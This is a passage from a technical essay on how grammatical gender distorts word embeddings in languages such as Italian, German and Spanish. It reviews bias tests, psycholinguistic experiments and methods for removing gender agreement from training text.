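| | Spanish | 2.38 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |

Both values are close to the maximum, and the choice of objects makes this grammatical result convincing. The nouns that are masculine in one list are feminine in the other, so a stereotype shared by both languages would raise one value and lower the other.

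The career-family results are less clear. In English, the effect size of 1.6 is close to the 1.81 that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found for male and female first names in an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, so a small collection of subtitles was evidently enough to reproduce the stereotype. The effect was not significant in German or Spanish, but that doesn't mean those subtitles were less sexist. The German test statistic is more than twice the English one, while the effect size is about half. If the lists were about equally long, the German career and family words lay further apart on average than the English ones but also varied much more within each list. Grammar is a likely cause of that variation, since a German list of career words mixes masculine, feminine and neuter nouns.

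The Spanish effect size, which the paper prints as "01.0", is probably a misprint. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) notes that a large effect size in WEAT doesn't guarantee high significance, but the two normally go together when the lists are of similar length. In Dutch, an effect size of 1.0 gave a *p*-value of 0.03. An effect size of about 0.1 would fit the Spanish *p*-value better.

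To separate the two influences, McCurdy and Serbetçi also made balanced lists for German and Spanish, with five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. Among masculine nouns, the difference between career and family words disappeared, with a test statistic of −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish. Among feminine nouns, the statistic was 0.80 in German, with an effect size of 1.1 and a *p*-value of 0.04, and 0.19 in Spanish. If grammar pushed every feminine noun a fixed distance towards the female words, the difference between the topics would be the same for both genders. Grammar and topic therefore seem to interact, which would make it harder to correct for grammar by subtracting a constant. McCurdy and Serbetçi don't explain the interaction, and with only five nouns in each group, one or two unusual words could have produced it.

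Their title says that grammatical gender "outweighs" topical bias. The German results support this, since the same embeddings gave effect sizes of 1.9 for grammar and 0.85 for topic, although the mixed genders in the career and family lists probably lowered the topic figure. The comparison with English is weaker evidence because the effect sizes, 1.9 in German and 1.6 in English, come from different words, and neither measures how far the words moved.

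The study was also small. The Italian text that Gonen and colleagues used was more than 150 times as long as any of these subtitle collections. The ten embeddings for each language came from the same text, so averaging them evened out the effects of the random starting numbers but not the peculiarities of the subtitles. Only two of the four languages have masculine and feminine nouns for things. Onnis and Lim (2024) later examined 26 gendered languages in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages* and also found that inanimate nouns lay nearer to the anchor word that matched their gender. This held when they compared words for the same thing, such as Italian *cucchiaio* (masculine) and Spanish *cuchara* (feminine), which both mean "spoon".

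### Matching the nouns for meaning

A researcher who works with a single language can't compare nouns, such as those for the sun and the moon, whose genders are reversed in another language. The nouns in the two target lists may therefore differ in stereotype as well as in grammatical gender. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan give the example of Spanish *moda* ("fashion"), which is feminine, and *baloncesto* ("basketball"), which is masculine. An embedding could place *moda* nearer to words for women and *baloncesto* nearer to words for men even if Spanish had no grammatical gender.

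They therefore built their lists from pairs of nouns that are close in meaning but differ in gender, such as Italian *molecola* ("molecule", feminine) and *atomo* ("atom", masculine). The pairs came from SimLex-999, a standard list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. One noun from each pair goes into the masculine list and the other into the feminine list, so any stereotype about chemistry should affect both lists about equally. They call this version GG-WEAT, for grammatical gender. With ready-made fastText vectors, its effect sizes were:

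| Language | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Polish | 1.85 |
| Spanish | 1.83 |
| French | 1.82 |
| Italian | 1.79 |
| German | 1.55 |

These vectors come from Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages, so the association in McCurdy and Serbetçi's subtitles wasn't caused by too little text. The order of the languages means little, for the reasons Schröder and colleagues give. The Polish value is still informative, because Kann found almost no sign of Polish gender along a single dimension of her word2vec vectors, whereas in fastText Polish nouns clearly lean towards the anchor words of their own gender. Noun endings, which fastText also uses, may account for some of the difference.

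Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan also score single words. They take a noun's average cosine with one set of anchor words, subtract its average cosine with the other and divide by the standard deviation of its cosines with all of them:

$$d(w)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

Spanish *fuerza* ("strength") had an effect size of 1.0 towards the female words, so grammar outweighed the stereotype. Someone auditing a list of words can use this version to find the ones that grammar may have affected most. But it can't separate grammar from stereotype when both associate a word with the same gender.

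### Comparing pairs of nouns

Many users of embeddings never compare anything with "father" or "mother". They want to know whether two nouns are similar, and for them the pair test of Gonen and colleagues is more relevant, because it uses no anchor words. Besides the Italian pairs, they tested the German translations of the same 529 pairs, which come from SimLex-999. They sorted the English pairs once by Italian gender and once by German gender, so each language has its own English baseline. The average cosine similarities were:

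| Pairs | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English, sorted by Italian gender | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English, sorted by German gender | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The English gap must come from the choice of pairs. When the pairs are sorted by German gender, it is more than half as large as the German gap. The nouns that share a gender in German are evidently also somewhat closer in meaning, perhaps by accident or because German gender partly follows meaning. After subtracting the English gap, the effect is about 0.033 in German and 0.048 in Italian, although the unadjusted gap is larger in German.

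The correction is only approximate. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan note that one can't expect English and another language to arrange meanings in exactly the same way. The training texts also differed in size, with 2.2 billion words for English, 815 million for German and 463 million for Italian. The two groups of pairs can also differ greatly in size. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan count 404 German pairs with different genders and only 124 with the same gender, so the average for the same-gender pairs is less certain.

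A difference of 0.05 in cosine similarity is hard to picture, and Gonen and colleagues also measured it in ranks. For a pair such as *parola* ("word") and *dizionario* ("dictionary"), they listed all the words in the vocabulary by their similarity to *parola* and noted the position of *dizionario*, and then did the reverse. The next table shows how many places further down the list a noun stood, on average, when the genders differed. A negative number means that the different-gender pairs were closer. The rows group the pairs by how similar people had rated them, on a scale from 0 to 10:

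| Rated similarity | Italian | Same pairs in English | German | Same pairs in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 8,063 | −4,511 | 27,679 | 4,149 |
| 4–7 | 4,884 | 1,891 | 7,985 | 4,367 |
| 0–4 | 12,469 | −4,225 | 34,280 | 21,420 |

The first row matters most in practice, because it contains the near-synonyms that a search for similar words should find. In Italian, these pairs had an average rank of 4,884 when the two words shared a gender and 12,947 when they did not. The English translations showed the opposite order, with an average rank of 6,978 for the same-gender pairs and 2,467 for the others. So gender did not just widen a gap that already existed between the two groups of Italian pairs.

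Ranks can exaggerate the effect of grammatical gender, however. Someone who looks at only the first ten results will miss a near-synonym whether it is at rank 4,884 or 12,947. A few very distant pairs can also greatly raise the average, so the typical pair is probably much closer than these figures suggest. Ranks are also hard to compare across languages, because the Italian vocabulary had about 161,000 words and the English and German ones about 360,000 each. A median, or the share of pairs in which one noun is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, would be easier to interpret.

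### Predicting gender from the vector

A classifier that predicts a noun's gender from its vector is the most sensitive of the three tests. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used a linear support vector classifier, which finds the flat boundary that separates masculine from feminine nouns with the widest margin. They trained it on 6,000 inanimate nouns per language, and it was right more than 96% of the time in all five languages, compared with 50% for guessing with equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns.

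Such accuracy shows that gender is present in the vectors and easy to extract, but not that it has much effect on similarity. Suppose that nouns have vectors of length 1 with 300 dimensions, and that gender adds 0.1 to every masculine noun and −0.1 to every feminine noun along one direction. If everything else about the nouns is spread evenly and at random over the dimensions, it varies along that direction with a standard deviation of about 0.058. Each gender's average is then about 1.7 standard deviations from the midpoint between the two, and a classifier that has found the direction will be right about 96% of the time.

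The same component hardly affects the cosine. It adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for two nouns of the same gender and subtracts 0.01 for two nouns of different genders, so the gap is only 0.02. To produce the Italian gap of 0.048, the component would have to be about 0.15, and the classifier would then be right more than 99% of the time. The effect on similarity would more than double, but accuracy would rise by only three or four percentage points. Real vectors are less tidy. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan found that the classifier was still about 75% accurate after they removed one direction, so gender isn't confined to a single direction. Still, large differences in the strength of the effect barely change an accuracy near 100%, just as they barely change an effect size near 2.

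A classifier can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with agreement. With fastText vectors, it can learn that nouns ending in *-ta* are usually feminine. If the singular of a noun is in the training set and its plural is in the test set, training has in effect already supplied the noun's gender. Keeping all forms of a noun in the same set avoids this. Accuracy also has to be compared with the result of always guessing the most frequent gender. About 71% of the Swedish nouns used by Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat have common gender, so an accuracy of 75% would have been little better than guessing common gender every time.

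The gap in the pair test is the most useful figure for judging whether an embedding is distorted enough to matter, because it is in the same units as the similarities that an application uses. WEAT is better if the application compares nouns with words for men and women, and it is best to report the average scores along with *d*. The classifier is most useful for checking whether any gender remains after an attempt to remove it.

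### Choosing the nouns

All three tests depend on the list of nouns, because even a few words for people or animals, such as "nurse" or "hen", can inflate the result. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan took nouns from text collections in which linguists had marked every word's gender, but only the Polish collection also marked which nouns were animate. For the other languages, they removed every noun on a published list of animate nouns. That list existed only in French and Spanish, so they used Google Translate to produce the others. As a second filter, they removed nouns that WordNet, a database of word meanings, classes as kinds of person. This filter wouldn't catch animals, and they couldn't apply it to German because there was no suitable German WordNet.

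In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li asked the language model GPT-5.3-mini for common inanimate nouns and kept those that occurred in at least ten Wikipedia sentences. They then checked the list by hand and removed words for people, occupations, relatives and animals, as well as proper names, rare forms and nouns whose gender varies. After balancing the genders, they had 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns. This is quicker than working from annotated text, but a language model can get a noun's gender wrong, so the labels are worth checking against a dictionary.

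Nouns with two genders are a particular problem in static embeddings. German *Gehalt* is neuter when it means "salary" and masculine when it means "content", but both uses share one vector. The test should leave out such words, and in German and Polish it should also leave out neuter nouns unless it has a separate group for them. It also helps to choose masculine and feminine nouns of similar frequency and, for WEAT, lists of equal length with well over eight words each. If the embedding covers two gendered languages, nouns whose gender differs between them are the best choice, because they allow the same check against stereotypes that McCurdy and Serbetçi used.

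## Is the association part of the noun's meaning?

Grammatical gender moves the vector for Spanish *luna* ("moon") towards "mother", but that alone doesn't make the shift an error. McCurdy and Serbetçi treat it as one because, in their view, it reflects only the forms of articles and other function words. If they are right, an engineer can remove the association without losing any information about the moon or about how Spanish speakers see it.

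The opposing view is that gender and meaning are connected. Gender may follow meaning, with nouns for similar things tending to share a gender. It may also shape meaning, if Spanish speakers, for example, come to think of the moon as feminine because *luna* is. Psychologists call the idea that grammar shapes thought neo-Whorfian, after the linguist Benjamin Whorf. Onnis and Lim argue that this could happen through language alone, because people could pick up masculine or feminine associations for spoons from the words that accompany "spoon", without any experience of spoons as male or female. However, agreement would produce the pattern they found in 26 languages even if speakers had no such associations.

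### Nouns for similar things

Some groups of nouns with related meanings share a gender. In German, the days, months and seasons are masculine and most trees are feminine. In Italian, many fruits are feminine while the trees they grow on are masculine, as with *mela* ("apple") and *melo* ("apple tree"). A noun's meaning can therefore help predict its gender, even when that meaning has nothing to do with men and women.

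In *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019), Adina Williams and colleagues tested whether such regularities appear across the vocabulary. They used fastText vectors for the nouns' translations in five languages without grammatical gender (English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Turkish), because agreement would have revealed the nouns' gender in vectors from the gendered languages themselves. If the vector for English "journey" helps to predict that Italian *viaggio* is masculine, the prediction can't be due to Italian articles.

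They compared these vectors with the nouns' genders in 18 languages by canonical correlation analysis. This method gives each gender a number and each of the vector's 50 dimensions a weight, and chooses them so that the two resulting scores correlate as strongly as possible:

$$(a^*,b^*)=\arg\max_{a,b}\ \operatorname{corr}(a^\top G,\;b^\top E)$$

*G* holds the genders of all the nouns, and *E* holds the vectors of their translations. For Spanish, this amounts to finding the direction in the English vector space that best separates the nouns that are masculine in Spanish from the feminine ones. Williams and colleagues chose the weights using three quarters of the nouns and calculated the correlation on the rest. They then repeated the procedure with 100,000 random reshufflings of the genders to get *p*-values, which they multiplied by 90 because they tested 90 pairs of languages.

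The correlation was significant for 55 of the 90 pairs. Japanese vectors gave a significant result for 13 of the 18 gendered languages, English and Mandarin vectors for 12 each, and Korean and Turkish vectors for 9 each. The number of languages with a significant correlation is given as 18 in the abstract but should be 15, since Slovak, Croatian and Ukrainian had none with any of the five sets of vectors. Williams and colleagues suspect that they had too few nouns for these languages. That is plausible for Croatian, which had fewer than 500, but less so for Ukrainian, which had 1,380, because at least two languages with fewer nouns than that gave a significant result with Japanese vectors.

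The English vectors may exaggerate the relation because fastText also uses spelling. English nouns in *-tion* often have French or Spanish counterparts with a similar ending, such as *nación*, and these are nearly always feminine. Japanese and Chinese writing offers hardly any such clues, but the vectors for those languages gave results at least as good, so spelling can't be the whole explanation.

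The results from the 15 languages are also not independent, because all of the 18 except Hebrew are Indo-European, and related languages have inherited many of the same genders. The direction that separates French nouns by gender is more like the Spanish and Italian ones than like the Polish one. Still, some relation between gender and meaning clearly exists, and it may explain why the English translations of German noun pairs were closer when the German genders matched.

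### Adjectives and verbs

If gender follows meaning, masculine and feminine nouns should also occur with somewhat different adjectives, even when the endings no longer differ. In *On the Relationships Between the Grammatical Genders of Inanimate Nouns*, the same researchers looked for this in Wikipedia text in six languages. They lemmatized the adjectives and verbs and dropped the rarest ones, where lemmatization mistakes were most likely. Then they calculated the mutual information between a noun's gender *G* and the adjective *A* that describes it:

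$$\mathrm{MI}(G;A)=\sum_{g,a}p(g,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(g,a)}{p(g)\,p(a)}$$

This is the PMI of a gender and an adjective, averaged over all noun-adjective pairs. It is 0 bits if the adjective reveals nothing about the gender. If a language has two equally common genders, it can't exceed 1 bit. The results, in bits, were:

| | German | Italian | Polish | Portuguese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
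| Inanimate nouns and adjectives | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Inanimate nouns and verbs (noun as object) | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.009 |
| Inanimate nouns and verbs (noun as subject) | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.009 |
| Animate nouns and adjectives | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.111 |

All these values are significant, but those for inanimate nouns are small. Even in Spanish, an adjective gives less than a tenth of a bit of information about the gender of the inanimate noun it describes. As a check, the researchers also tested whether gender was related to grammatical case or number, where they expected no relationship, and found less than 0.001 bits in every language.

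Kann's negative result with lemmatized text doesn't necessarily conflict with this. She used a little over two hundred concepts, while the Wikipedia study used about 5,500 to 10,700 inanimate nouns per language, and a larger sample can detect a weaker relation.

Mutual information is symmetric, so these figures can't show whether gender influences the choice of adjective. They also don't show whether the adjectives are stereotypes, because "wooden" and "annual" would count just as much as "delicate" and "strong".

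### Holding meaning fixed

A noun's gender can be correlated with the adjectives used with it even if writers ignore gender. Suppose that half of a language's nouns name tools and half name places, and that 80% of the tools but 20% of the places are masculine. "Heavy" makes up 10% of the adjectives that writers use with tools and 2% of those they use with places, whatever the noun's gender. It then makes up 8.4% of the adjectives used with masculine nouns (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2%) and 3.6% of those used with feminine nouns.

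Stanczak and colleagues tried to remove this kind of effect with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows show what influences what. In their graph, a noun's meaning influences both its gender and the adjectives that writers use with it, and gender may also influence the adjectives directly. The neo-Whorfian claim concerns only the direct influence of gender. To isolate it, they estimated which adjectives writers would choose if every noun had gender *g* but kept its meaning *n*:

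$$p(a\mid \mathrm{do}(G=g))=\sum_{n}p(a\mid g,n)\,p(n)$$

An ordinary comparison weights each meaning by how common it is among nouns of one gender. This formula weights it by how common it is among all nouns, so both genders get the same mix of meanings. In the example, "heavy" makes up 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% of the adjectives for both genders.

They applied this to Wikipedia text in five languages, with between 814 and 953 common inanimate nouns in each. To represent meaning without agreement, they trained word2vec on lemmatized text from which they had deleted all the adjectives. They also built a second set of vectors, for fewer nouns, from WordNet's links between related words, which don't depend on running text. The mutual information between gender and adjectives, in bits, was:

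| Language | word2vec | word2vec, meaning fixed | WordNet | WordNet, meaning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.526 | 0.00012 | 0.412 | 0.00002 |
| Spanish | 0.238 | 0.00005 | 0.418 | 0.00001 |
| Hebrew | 0.331 | 0.00080 | 0.423 | 0.00001 |
| Polish | 0.545 | 0.00017 | 0.533 | 0.0000009 |
| Portuguese | 0.413 | 0.00017 | 0.414 | 0.00009 |

In every language, the value falls from between 0.24 and 0.55 to below 0.001. Stanczak and colleagues call the remaining relationship insignificant in their abstract, but their permutation test found a significant effect in all five languages with both kinds of vector. The test used 100 of the adjectives and compared a model trained on the real genders with models trained on shuffled ones. They acknowledge the result later in the paper and describe the effect as minuscule, and it is far too small to matter in practice.

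The fall looks steeper than it should because the starting values are probably inflated. The German value of 0.526 is 17 times the 0.031 in the earlier Wikipedia study. That study used 4,129 frequent German adjectives, whereas Stanczak and colleagues used almost 110,000, most of which must be rare. An adjective that occurs only once seems to predict its noun's gender perfectly. Stanczak and colleagues also used far fewer nouns, and dividing a few hundred nouns into any two groups will produce some difference in their adjectives.

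The values near zero also need caution. Within one language a noun normally has only one gender, so the model is never trained on the same meaning with both genders and has to extrapolate. It has 200 numbers describing each noun's meaning and may learn to ignore the gender. The Polish results give some reason to suspect this. The Polish WordNet vectors capture meaning poorly, and their correlation with people's similarity ratings is only 0.09. Stanczak and colleagues point out that if vectors were too poor to predict gender at all, holding meaning fixed would leave the mutual information unchanged. But Polish has the lowest value in the table.

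### Experiments with speakers

Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing nouns that have opposite genders in two languages. Lera Boroditsky, Lauren Schmidt and Webb Phillips did so in the best-known experiment on the subject, described in a 2003 book chapter. In Kann's account, they chose 24 nouns with opposite genders in German and Spanish, and asked native speakers of each language for the first three adjectives that came to mind for each noun. The test was in English to keep out gendered articles and endings. English speakers then rated each adjective as masculine or feminine.

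The ratings matched the nouns' genders in the speakers' native languages. For "key", which is masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, German speakers gave words such as "hard", "heavy" and "jagged", and Spanish speakers gave "beautiful", "elegant" and "fragile". The example became famous, but the researchers never published the full study.

Mickan and colleagues (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, failed to replicate the result in two experiments. One was a word association task like the original, and in the other they tested whether people recognised an adjective faster after seeing a matching noun. They concluded that the original result came either from some undocumented detail of the procedure or from chance.

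Other experiments have found effects, and the type of task seems to matter most. *Grammatical gender and linguistic relativity* (Samuel, Cole and Eacott, 2019) reviewed 43 pieces of research. According to *Cognitive effects of grammatical gender in L2 acquisition of Spanish* (Locklear and Parker, 2025), the review found more support for an effect when people had to give an object a sex or a male or female voice than when they had to judge its properties. One would expect this if people were simply using their knowledge of grammar, because someone who must choose a voice for a fork has little other basis for the choice.

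The same explanation could apply to learners. Locklear and Parker describe a 2011 study by Kurinski and Sera, in which English-speaking students were more likely to choose voices that matched the Spanish genders after only ten weeks of Spanish lessons. The students had learned the genders, but their idea of a fork may not have changed.

Locklear and Parker's own experiment went against the neo-Whorfian prediction. They asked English speakers to match nouns with adjectives that people associate with men or women. For two groups of nouns, participants who knew no Spanish chose adjectives that matched the Spanish gender more often than participants who had learned Spanish did. People who don't know a noun's gender can't be influenced by it, so a match between gender and adjective is weak evidence of influence unless the experiment includes a comparison group who don't know the language.

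The most careful recent test is *A conceptual replication of an implicit test of grammatical gender effects* (Mahajan and Durgin, 2025). It repeated a 1993 study by Konishi, which reported that German and Spanish speakers rated things with masculine names as more "potent", meaning stronger and larger. People tend to associate potency with men, but the ratings never mention gender, so participants are less likely to guess the purpose. Mahajan and Durgin published their plans in advance and used an automatic procedure to find common nouns with opposite genders in the two languages.

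In their first experiment, 240 German and Spanish speakers rated 82 nouns in English. Masculine nouns received slightly lower potency ratings than feminine ones, the opposite of what Konishi had found, and the odds against the hypothesis were 24.5 to 1. In the second, 360 people rated the nouns in their native languages, and the difference was practically zero, with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of no effect. The Spanish half of this experiment is less clear, because the ratings didn't produce the usual potency scale and the researchers had to substitute the nearest equivalent.

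Flint and Ivanova (2024), in *Testing a Distributional Account of Grammatical Gender Effects on Semantic Gender Perception*, connected the question to embeddings. They tested 432 native speakers of English, Spanish and German, each in their own language, on 36 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German. In each trial, a participant saw a noun and chose the better of two adjectives for it, one associated with men and one with women. Spanish speakers tended to choose the adjective that matched the noun's gender. German speakers showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

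The cosine similarity between noun and adjective in fastText vectors helped to predict people's choices in all three languages. English has no grammatical gender, so the vectors must have captured some ordinary associations that don't depend on it. In Spanish, the noun's gender improved the prediction even after Flint and Ivanova accounted for these similarities. They suggest that fastText is an imperfect model of word use, or that gender also affects people in some other way.

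The choice of adjectives suggests a simpler explanation. The Spanish list included *masculino* and *femenino*, which are also the grammatical terms. A Spanish speaker asked whether *llave* ("key") is *femenina* may just give its grammatical gender. Every participant saw each of the six masculine adjectives paired once with each of the six feminine ones, so at least one of these two words appeared in 11 of the 36 trials. The German list did not include the grammatical terms, and some of its supposedly masculine adjectives, such as *sterbend* ("dying") and *beruflich* ("professional"), have little to do with men. The difference between the two languages may therefore be partly due to the adjectives used.

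Together, the experiments do not rule out a small effect in some tasks and perhaps in some languages, but they cover a narrow range. In *The influence of grammatical gender on the conceptualization of the world*, Fatemi (2024) reviewed a decade of research and found a bias towards German and English. Many of the studies also ignored the neuter.

### Asking language models for adjectives

Mihaylov and Shtedritski (2024), in *What an Elegant Bridge*, repeated the adjective experiment with language models instead of people. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to describe common nouns in ten gendered languages, 50 times for each noun. They translated the adjectives into English, which removed the gendered endings. They then trained a classifier to predict from the translated adjectives whether the noun was masculine or feminine. Its accuracy ranged from 54% for Hindi to 69% for Greek.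 Llama-2-7B, a comparable model, gave similar results.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. In Italian, the classifier was right for 73.0% of masculine nouns and 54.3% of feminine ones, and its overall accuracy was 68.2%. These numbers are consistent only if about three quarters of the test nouns were masculine, although Mihaylov and Shtedritski describe balancing the genders. Always answering "masculine" would then have been more accurate than using the classifier. The average of the two accuracies, about 64%, is a fairer measure and is still above chance.

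Mihaylov and Shtedritski also trained classifiers on nine of the languages and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy was between 49% and 63%, with Hindi just below chance. They conclude that the neo-Whorfian hypothesis applies to language models, but shared meaning explains the transfer between languages at least as well. All ten languages are Indo-European, and related languages often give the same thing the same gender. The sun is masculine in Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, so a classifier that has learned from three of them to link "bright" with masculine nouns will do well on the fourth. Showing that gender itself influences the model would require comparing nouns that have opposite genders in different languages, as Boroditsky and her colleagues did.

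### Deciding what to remove

These findings are compatible because gender can be related to a noun's vector in several ways at once. Agreement has a large effect on the vectors, and lemmatizing the text removes most of that effect. A weak relation remains because nouns with similar meanings often share a gender and appear with similar adjectives. Once meaning is also held constant, gender explains almost nothing about the choice of adjective. This is consistent with most indirect experiments, which did not find an effect on speakers.

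Even when nouns of the same gender are related in meaning, that doesn't justify associating them with words for men or women. The German days of the week are all masculine and share a topic, but they have nothing to do with men. Flint and Ivanova also measured how close their 36 nouns were to "man" and "woman" in fastText vectors. In English, the nouns that are feminine in Spanish did not differ from those that are feminine in German. In Spanish and German, the two groups did differ, and in each language the nouns that are feminine there were relatively closer to "woman". For these nouns, then, the association comes from the language's grammar and not from anything the things they name have in common.

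Someone who uses vectors to compare meanings or measure prejudice should therefore remove the effect of agreement, which causes an easily measured distortion. Doing so is unlikely to remove a real association in speakers' minds, since experiments have had such trouble finding one.

Removing information until no classifier can predict gender would be a mistake, however, because in German it would also remove some of what distinguishes trees from days of the week. A better target is the accuracy a classifier reaches without any help from agreement. One can estimate this by adapting the method of Williams and colleagues and training a classifier to predict German gender from the vectors of the nouns' English translations. If that classifier is right 60% of the time where chance would give 50%, then an accuracy of about 60% on the cleaned German vectors doesn't mean the cleaning has failed. Word2vec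 is the safer choice for the English vectors, because fastText could pick up gender from endings such as *-tion*.

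## Removing gender marking from the training text

Gender agreement affects a noun's vector through the words around the noun, so someone who has the training text can remove most of the effect by changing those words and retraining. They can lemmatize the whole text, lemmatize only the context words (the neighbours from which the program learns a word's vector), or change all the context words to one gender. Many users have only the finished vectors, and recent work such as *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* looks for the gender signal there instead of retraining.

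### What each method keeps

The Italian sentence *il lungo viaggio è durato molto* means "the long journey lasted a long time". With *gita* ("trip") it becomes *la lunga gita è durata molto*. A program that learns vectors for the two nouns sees these neighbours:

| Context words | Neighbours of *viaggio* | Neighbours of *gita* |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | *il, lungo, è, durato, molto* | *la, lunga, è, durata, molto* |
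| Lemmatized | *il, lungo, essere, durare, molto* | *il, lungo, essere, durare, molto* |
| Changed to feminine | *la, lunga, è, durata, molto* | *la, lunga, è, durata, molto* |

Either change gives the two nouns identical neighbours, but lemmatization also removes the tense of the verb.

Full lemmatization reduces the nouns themselves, as well as their neighbours, to their dictionary forms. The singular *gita* and the plural *gite* share one vector, and so do *lungo* and *lunga*. It is the simplest method, because any embedding program can train on the result. McCurdy and Serbetçi used it for their subtitles and also merged pronouns such as "he" and "she". Anyone who uses the embedding has to lemmatize their own text before looking words up, and a program that writes Italian can't use the vectors to choose between *lungo* and *lunga*. Each vector also benefits from more examples when forms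 are merged. Gonen and colleagues cite earlier research on Hebrew in which using lemmas helped embeddings capture similarity of meaning. Full lemmatization may be good enough for someone who only wants to compare the meanings of nouns.

If the program lemmatizes only the context words, *gita*, *gite*, *lungo* and *lunga* all keep their own vectors, but those vectors lose the information about number and tense carried by the forms of neighbouring words. Gonen and colleagues consider this a real loss because a plural noun denotes several things, whereas the gender of an inanimate noun is mostly arbitrary.

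Changing all context words to one gender keeps number and tense, but it is the most demanding method because the program needs the feminine or masculine counterpart of every article, adjective and participle.

### Training with altered neighbours

Gonen and colleagues tested the two methods that leave the target words (the words whose vectors the program learns) unchanged. They used the January 2018 Italian and German Wikipedias and looked up each context word in a morphological analyser, which lists a word's possible lemmas and features such as gender and number. They used Morph-it! for Italian and DEMorphy for German.

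Lemmatization replaced each context word with its lemma. Changing a word to masculine involved searching for a masculine form with the same lemma and otherwise the same features. Nouns in the context were left unchanged because nouns don't agree with one another in gender.

An ordinary word2vec program can't train on such data, because it reads one text and uses every word both as a target and as a neighbour. Skip-gram itself learns separate vectors for a word as a target and as a neighbour, so the two vocabularies can differ. A version of word2vec called word2vecf allows this, so it can learn from the pair *gita* and *lungo* even though the text has *lunga*. The vectors had 300 dimensions and came from windows of four words on each side, and the vocabulary included only words that occurred at least 50 times.

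FastText would be a poor choice for this purpose, because it would still pick up gender from the nouns' endings.

### How gender leaks back

Gonen and colleagues removed only a small part of the effect in their first attempts. They traced the problem to four kinds of leak, all involving common words.

One problem comes from how the compilers of the Morph-it! dictionary assigned lemmas. They gave *dei* and *delle*, the masculine and feminine plural forms of "of the", different lemmas, *del* and *della*. After lemmatization, masculine nouns appear next to *del* and feminine ones next to *della*, so gender is as visible as before. Changing the gender of these words fails too, because the program looks for a counterpart with the same lemma and doesn't find one. The solution was to match such forms by hand. The list for lemmatization has only 29 groups, mostly articles, pronouns and prepositions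 fused with articles, and each group gets an invented lemma.

This short list wrongly groups *gli*, a masculine plural article, with the singular articles *il*, *lo* and *la*. The matching list for gender change also turns *gli* into the singular *la*, although it correctly turns the other masculine plural article, *i*, into *le*. Masculine plurals that take *gli*, such as *alberi* ("trees"), therefore still have different neighbours from feminine plurals.

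Many German word forms can belong to more than one gender. *Eine* ("a") is nearly always feminine, but it has a rare masculine reading, as in *der eine Hund* ("the one dog"). A program that changes everything to masculine finds this reading and leaves the word unchanged, so *eine* continues to mark feminine nouns. Gonen and colleagues tried replacing the ambiguous words with their lemmas (dictionary forms), but this didn't improve the results. Their solution was to lemmatize all the German context words. The ambiguity then matters less, because both readings of *eine* have the same lemma, *ein*.

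Other words have several lemmas. *Usato* and *usata*, the masculine and feminine forms of "used", can each belong to the verb *usare* ("to use") or to the adjective *usato*. If the program always picks the verb for one form and the adjective for the other, the lemma reveals the gender. Choosing a lemma at random each time the word occurs fixes this, because both forms then produce the same mixture of lemmas. Gonen and colleagues report that this improved the results of Italian lemmatization by 25%, probably meaning percentage points. The method often mistakes verbs for adjectives and vice versa, but these errors no longer depend on gender.

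The last leak arises when a word has two counterparts in the other gender. The feminine *delle* corresponds to both *dei* and *degli*, and which one a masculine noun takes depends on the next sound. *Dei* is much more common. Suppose that masculine nouns occur with *dei* 80 times and with *degli* 20 times, while feminine nouns occur with *delle* 100 times. The two groups then have these counts:

| Treatment of *delle* | Masculine nouns (*dei*, *degli*) | Feminine nouns (*dei*, *degli*) | Cosine |
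|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to *degli* | (80, 20) | (0, 100) | 0.24 |
| Changed to *dei* | (80, 20) | (100, 0) | 0.97 |

Changing *delle* to *degli* would turn a rare masculine form into a new marker of feminine nouns. To avoid this, Gonen and colleagues had the program choose the counterpart closest in frequency to the original word. Changing everything to feminine avoids most of the problem, because *dei* and *degli* both become *delle* and the cosine is 1. They suggest this is probably why changing Italian to feminine worked much better than changing it to masculine.

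### How much of the effect disappears

Gonen and colleagues repeated their pair test on the retrained vectors. They count only the part of the gap between same-gender and different-gender pairs that exceeds the English one:

$$\text{reduction}=\frac{\text{gap before}-\text{gap after}}{\text{gap before}-\text{English gap}}$$

For the best Italian method, this gives

$$\frac{0.057-0.013}{0.057-0.009}=\frac{0.044}{0.048}=91.67\%$$

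In German, lemmatizing the context words reduced the gap from 0.076 to 0.043, exactly the English value, so the reduction is 0.033/0.033, or 100%. The paper gives the other attempts only as percentages, but the formula also yields the gap that each one left:

| Language | Change to the context words | Remaining gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Lemmatized | 0.051 | 12.50% |
| | Changed to masculine, without repairs | 0.040 | 35.42% |
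| | Lemmatized, with forms matched by hand | 0.024 | 68.75% |
| | Changed to feminine, with repairs | 0.013 | 91.67% |
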